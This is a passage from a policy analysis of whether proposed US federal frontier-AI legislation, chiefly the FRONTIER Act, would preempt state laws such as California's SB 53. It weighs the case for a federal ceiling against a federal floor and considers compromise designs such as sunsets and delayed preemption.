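Section 9 has no sunset, so the bar would last until Congress repealed it. It also has no delayed start, so it would ordinarily take effect on the day the bill became law. The federal duties would start later. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing verification organizations. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and retain auditors.

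Suppose the same text became law on March 1, 2027. The Commerce rules would be due by August 28, and the first federal frameworks by March 1, 2028. If "new" means additional to the federal duties, developers could argue that California's framework requirement became unenforceable on the first day, leaving up to a year with no enforceable framework duty. California's law would still apply during that period if "new" means later in time. Congress could avoid the problem by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

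### Five state laws under the two clauses

The table shows how each clause would apply if its bill became law in early 2027. It covers four kinds of existing law and a hypothetical 2028 law that requires companies to get a state license before training a frontier model.

| State law | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework duty probably barred; other reporting duties uncertain | Depends on the meaning of "new" |
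| Illinois's audit duty | Probably barred | Depends on the meaning of "new" |
| California's AB 2013 | Almost certainly barred | Probably survives |
| Child-safety chatbot law | Uncertain | Survives |
| 2028 training license | Barred until the sunset | Probably barred if it concerns catastrophic risk |

SB 53 might survive in part under the June draft because its duties apply at different times. A safety framework governs testing and decisions before release, which count as development, while a report on an incident involving a released model concerns events after deployment. California could argue that its required summaries of risks from internal use also concern events after deployment, because Section 121 defines deployment as making a model "available for use" without specifying that the user must be outside the company.

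AB 2013 is more likely to survive under the July bill because section 9 covers training disclosures only if they relate to catastrophic risk. California requires training-data summaries from developers in general, and the summaries are not safety reports. A developer could argue that a summary relates to catastrophic risk because it might reveal whether a model had learned from dangerous biological data, but that connection is weak.

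The July bill's clearest improvement over the June draft is its treatment of the chatbot law. Under the June draft, the law's survival could depend on whether companies had to retrain their models to comply. The July bill preserves laws protecting minors without that condition.

The licensing law is the hardest case under the July bill. Section 9 treats certification "or other approval" before training as part of outside auditing if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. A state could argue that its licensing law is not covered, because this part of the bill covers assessments by a "person other than its developer" and courts usually presume that "person" does not include a government. But context can override that presumption, and the words "registration" and "other approval" suggest that Congress had government licensing in mind. A license based on a data center's electricity use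 would fall outside the clause.

A state law that let officials suspend a dangerous model after release might also fall outside section 9, because a suspension is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Under the bill, federal officials can stop a model over imminent catastrophic risk only through the Commerce Department's emergency orders, but this limit does not mention states. A developer challenging the state law would have to argue that state suspensions were an obstacle to the federal scheme.

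### From a ceiling to a floor

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that changes its federal standards from a maximum limit on state rules to a minimum that states may exceed. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised to release the full text later.

Under a true floor, all five state laws in the table could stand, including the 2028 license. But if the bill preserved only "more stringent" state laws, as the health privacy statute does, courts would have to compare duties that differ in kind. For example, it is not obvious whether Illinois's annual compliance audit is stricter than continuous assessment by a federally licensed organization. A clause stating that nothing in the act preempts state frontier safety laws would avoid that comparison and make an obstacle argument like Honda's in *Geier* much harder. The update would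 still displace some state lawsuits if it kept the immunity for verification organizations.

The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA), and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) announced an outline of a separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act's effect on particular state laws will depend on the statutory text that follows.

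### The Senate proposals

Senate negotiators were considering pairing a stronger federal law with preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report on their September draft, which would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The override could range from one-to-one preemption to a bar on every state law about AI. If it were worded like the medical device clause in *Riegel*, it could block negligence suits as well as state statutes.

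Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the talks had already run into disputes that month over how far the bill should go, though she still considered it the most likely route to action in 2026. By October, Senator Cantwell had her own frontier AI framework. Londono (2026) responded for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, insisting that any federal framework be "a unifying, preemptive statute".

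Senator Blackburn, who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, also supports some preemption. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, her proposal would impose a duty of care on developers and preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This preemption could extend beyond the FRONTIER Act's three subjects, for example to a state requirement to install a particular safeguard.

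### What happens in January 2027

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it has not passed will expire then. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them and restart the committee process.

Control of Congress changes at the same time, which may help Trahan's floor. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption before Trahan agreed, according to Bullock, and a House Democratic commission on AI said the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". But a floor would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Trump's December 2025 order called for a federal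 law that preempts conflicting state rules.

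## The arguments for a ceiling and for a floor

A federal floor guards against states that regulate too little, and a ceiling guards against states that regulate too much. In *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), the law professor William Buzbee argued that the two are asymmetrical. State legislatures and juries can add to a floor that proves too weak, but under a ceiling a single federal decision-maker has the only say, and no other institution can make up for a rule that is mistaken or out of date. However, states cannot relax a floor that is too strict.

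Floors also have drawbacks. Buzbee (2009) observed that companies under a floor often face several lawmakers and overlapping duties. The case for a ceiling on state AI regulation rests largely on those overlaps.

### What many state laws would cost

Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backs the FRONTIER Act, said in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that he wants "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards, instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The worry about a patchwork is that each state's law adds legal work, filings and deadlines, even when the laws share a goal.

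The large cost estimates come from privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, extrapolated from the costs of existing laws to estimate that fifty different state privacy laws would cost the US economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. A 2019 assessment prepared for California's Department of Justice put the initial cost of complying with that state's privacy act at up to $55 billion. That figure is a cost per company, from $50,000 for the smallest to $2 million for the largest, multiplied by the number of companies covered.

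Those totals are large because privacy laws apply to hundreds of thousands of businesses, whereas the frontier laws apply to a handful. Suppose each state's frontier law cost a developer $1 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heavier duties, would spend 0.6% of its revenue complying with three such laws and 10% complying with fifty. Cost is therefore a weak argument for preempting today's three laws, but it would be a serious one if there were fifty that differed.

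There is also evidence that complying with California's SB 53 costs little. According to Bullock, xAI satisfies the law with a framework that describes its safety practices in cursory terms, though this is also a complaint about the law's strength.

Supporters of the 2025 moratorium often cited the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced that year. But the National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 measures that states adopted or enacted, and many of those dealt with matters such as government's own use of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 210 bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI, of which about 20 passed. Even fewer laws bind the companies that build models. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three frontier developer laws among the several state laws that impose obligations on developers.

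Supporters of a ceiling can reply that three is only the start. Illinois has already added an audit duty, and the next state may add something else.

### One model sold in fifty states

A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it nationwide. If one state dictates how to train it, the developer must follow that rule everywhere, build a second model or leave the state. The strictest state would in effect set the rule for customers in the other 49.

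In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, pork producers challenged a California law requiring at least 24 square feet for each breeding pig. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and the producers argued that farms everywhere would have to change because the cuts from a single pig go to many states. They asked the Supreme Court to adopt a rule against state laws whose practical effect is to control business in other states. No justice accepted that rule. The law treated California farmers and out-of-state farmers alike, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that companies selling in several states "must normally comply with the laws of those various States".

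The producers also argued that the burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed California's benefits. They lost that argument too, 5 to 4, even though five justices thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Justice Barrett, voted for California because she thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against a moral interest in animal welfare. An AI company could try the same argument with better evidence of cost. The state would answer that its law prevents deaths, a benefit that judges are more used to weighing.

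*Ross* therefore leaves the complaint mostly to Congress but doesn't address what Congress should do. The right response depends on what a state law requires. A rule about training changes the model for everyone, but a rule about a chatbot's answers may not, because a developer can often filter answers by the user's location. A requirement to publish a safety framework or report an incident doesn't change the model.

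The complaint is strongest where states contradict each other. If one state required a chatbot to refuse a request that another state required it to answer, the developer couldn't satisfy both by following the stricter rule and would need two versions. The three frontier laws don't conflict in this way.

Environmental law offers a test for sorting these cases. Glicksman and Levy's *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption By Federal Environmental Regulation* (2008) examines when states acting separately create a problem that only a ceiling can solve. They found that the need for uniformity supports a limited ceiling for cars and trucks, since manufacturers want to sell the same models in every state. They found little evidence to support a broad ceiling for stationary sources of pollution, such as factories, which each operate in a single state.

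On that test, a frontier model resembles a car, and state rules on how to build models are good candidates for a ceiling. But the July FRONTIER Act mostly preempts state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Developers can follow those rules without changing the product, so the bill's ceiling applies largely where the uniformity argument is weakest. The remaining argument for uniformity is the cost of duplicate paperwork, which Congress could also reduce by requiring states to accept a copy of the federal filing.

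### Does federal expertise require a ceiling?

Bullock gives the fullest version of the argument that regulating frontier AI is a job for the federal government. Bullock argues that AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Serious regulation may then be necessary, and only the federal government has the expertise, resources and constitutional role to carry it out. Because agencies cannot build that capacity in a few months, Bullock argues that Congress should start now.

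His best evidence is the Illinois audit. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, which pushes auditors to compete by causing the least trouble. The Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to write rules against this, whereas the June draft would have let a federal agency license auditors, revoke their licenses and police conflicts of interest.

Bullock also points to June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. He argues that, whether or not the decision was wise, officials had to improvise with powers written for other purposes, and the company got no due process.

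All of this supports a federal rule but not a ceiling, because a federal agency could license auditors and hire experts just as well if Illinois kept its own audit. Bullock himself wanted the June draft's preemption narrowed.

The argument supports a ceiling only if state rules also interfere with federal work. They might do so if a state demanded details of a vulnerability that federal officials want kept secret, or took up the time of the few people able to assess a model. But SB 53 already lets developers redact published documents to protect national security, and if a company cannot obey both state and federal law, ordinary conflict preemption displaces the state law even without a ceiling.

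The capacity argument also depends on who runs the agency. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. A reluctant secretary would weaken federal oversight under either a floor or a ceiling, but under a ceiling there might be no state oversight to make up for it.

### Could a ceiling keep up with AI?

Supporters of a floor first argue that Congress moves slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The administration had dismissed worries about AI security, but a single model announcement that April helped change its position, and by June it had forced a model off the market. The states had already acted, and Congress borrowed from them. Bullock reports that some of the June draft's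 transparency provisions repeat SB 53 almost verbatim.

If a ceiling had frozen state law at the start of 2025, Congress would have had no SB 53 to copy. Bullock's larger concern is that broad preemption would lock in "a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework" before states pass the stronger measures he expects between 2027 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny.

One reply is that a statute can stay the same while the rules under it change. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, agrees that freezing rules in place "won't work". He argues in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, that competing verifiers can adapt faster than legislators if they are accountable for results. In the same collection, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank,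 makes a similar case for pairing a light federal standard with outside auditors.

This is a good answer to part of the problem, because verifiers can apply a general duty to new dangers without waiting for Congress. But neither verifiers nor an agency can create a duty that the statute lacks, and the power to update rules doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

Mortgage lending shows the risk. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, exempted them from state laws against predatory home loans and substituted a weaker standard of its own. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012) found evidence that the exempted banks' loans then became riskier in states with strong laws. Congress didn't narrow the exemption until 2010, after the crash. This is only one case,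 and the agency may have been unusually friendly to banks because their fees fund it, but Buzbee's theory predicts this kind of failure.

### Whose voters should decide?

Supporters of a ceiling think a national majority should set the rules for a national product, because voters in Ohio cannot remove a California legislator whose rules shape the AI products they use. This is a fair objection to a floor, and it stands even though the Supreme Court in *Ross* tolerated state laws that affect people in other states.

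A better reply is that, under a floor, Congress could still override a harmful state law once it saw the harm, without barring in advance every law that a state might pass. But if Congress is too slow to strengthen a weak federal rule, it is also too slow to override a bad state law. The choice then depends partly on which mistake is easier to undo. Only Congress can lift a ceiling, while states do correct their own laws. Colorado, for example, replaced its controversial law on algorithmic bias with lighter requirements that businesses preferred.

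Glicksman and Levy's reasoning suggests that states tend to overregulate when the benefits stay in the state and the costs fall on outsiders. Much of the benefit of frontier safety rules goes to outsiders, since a catastrophe that California prevents would probably have hurt people far beyond it. California also bears a good share of the costs because many of the leading developers are there, so it has reason to regulate too little. The concern about overregulation applies more to Illinois and New York, which have fewer developers to lose.

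### Would a floor pass?

Congress may have to accept a ceiling to pass any federal AI law. Republicans have made preemption their main demand, and a floor would need some of their votes. On this view, rejecting a ceiling would leave the country with no federal standard and would build no federal capacity.

The midterm elections weakened this argument but didn't remove it. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) suggests the result could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. Some Republicans also want to protect state power. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah said the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

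Preemption also loses votes. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in 2025, when it came with no federal standard. Bullock warns that a broad clause creates opposition among groups with no stake in frontier safety, such as parents who want rules for chatbots, and offers them nothing in return. A narrow ceiling might pass, but the record so far gives little reason to think a broad one is easier to pass than a floor.

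### Where the main parties stand

The White House wants federal law to displace conflicting state laws and has pressed states directly. In 2026 it wrote to Utah calling a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia "unfixable". The bill died in the state senate. Fiefia then unseated a sitting senator (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The administration has also become more willing to regulate at the federal level. After the Mythos announcement, it ordered a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release, and officials considered mandatory licensing.

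AI companies generally prefer one national rule but have disagreed about what should happen until Congress writes it. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government, and Google also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium and endorsed SB 53 that September, saying it would prefer a federal law but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

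State attorneys general from both parties have opposed losing their powers. Forty of them wrote to Congress against the moratorium in May 2025, and 36 wrote again that November when House leaders tried to revive it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

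Safety groups are more divided. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the July bill's preemption. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called the same bill "very much a step in the right direction" but said important issues remained.

### Designs between the two

One-to-one preemption has changed the most minds. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because its preemption clause was too broad. It endorsed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues the bill addresses, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Bullock considers such a trade "a very reasonable compromise" if the federal duties are robust.

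The trade protects state power over everything Congress leaves alone. It does less to prevent lock-in, because a state that finds a weakness in the federal audit cannot fix it. It also gives companies a reason to seek a weak federal duty on every subject, since even a weak duty would displace the state's.

A sunset clause addresses lock-in directly, though three years is a long time in AI, and Congress can extend the date, as it did with the pause on internet taxes. Which provisions expire matters as much as when they expire. Companies lose little by letting the deadline pass if the federal duties end along with the preemption, but if only the preemption ends, they have a strong interest in helping Congress write a better law before then.

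Delaying preemption until the federal rules take effect is the easiest of these designs to defend. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on AI auditing, asked the FRONTIER Act's sponsors to keep state laws in force "until their federal replacements are ready". Developers would face overlapping rules for longer, but the delay would prevent a gap in oversight and make companies want the Commerce Department to finish its rules on time. Preemption would have to begin when a final rule takes effect rather than on a fixed date, since an agency can miss a deadline.

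Congress could also set one standard and let states enforce it. State attorneys general have been able to sue over violations of the federal health privacy rules since 2009. A similar arrangement for AI would address the worry that the Commerce Department would be reluctant to enforce the law, because fifty other offices could bring cases. Courts in different states might interpret the standard differently, but companies would face far less variation than under fifty statutes. However, attorneys general could enforce only the duties that Congress wrote, so a state would have no rule to sue under if a model caused harm in a way Congress didn't foresee.
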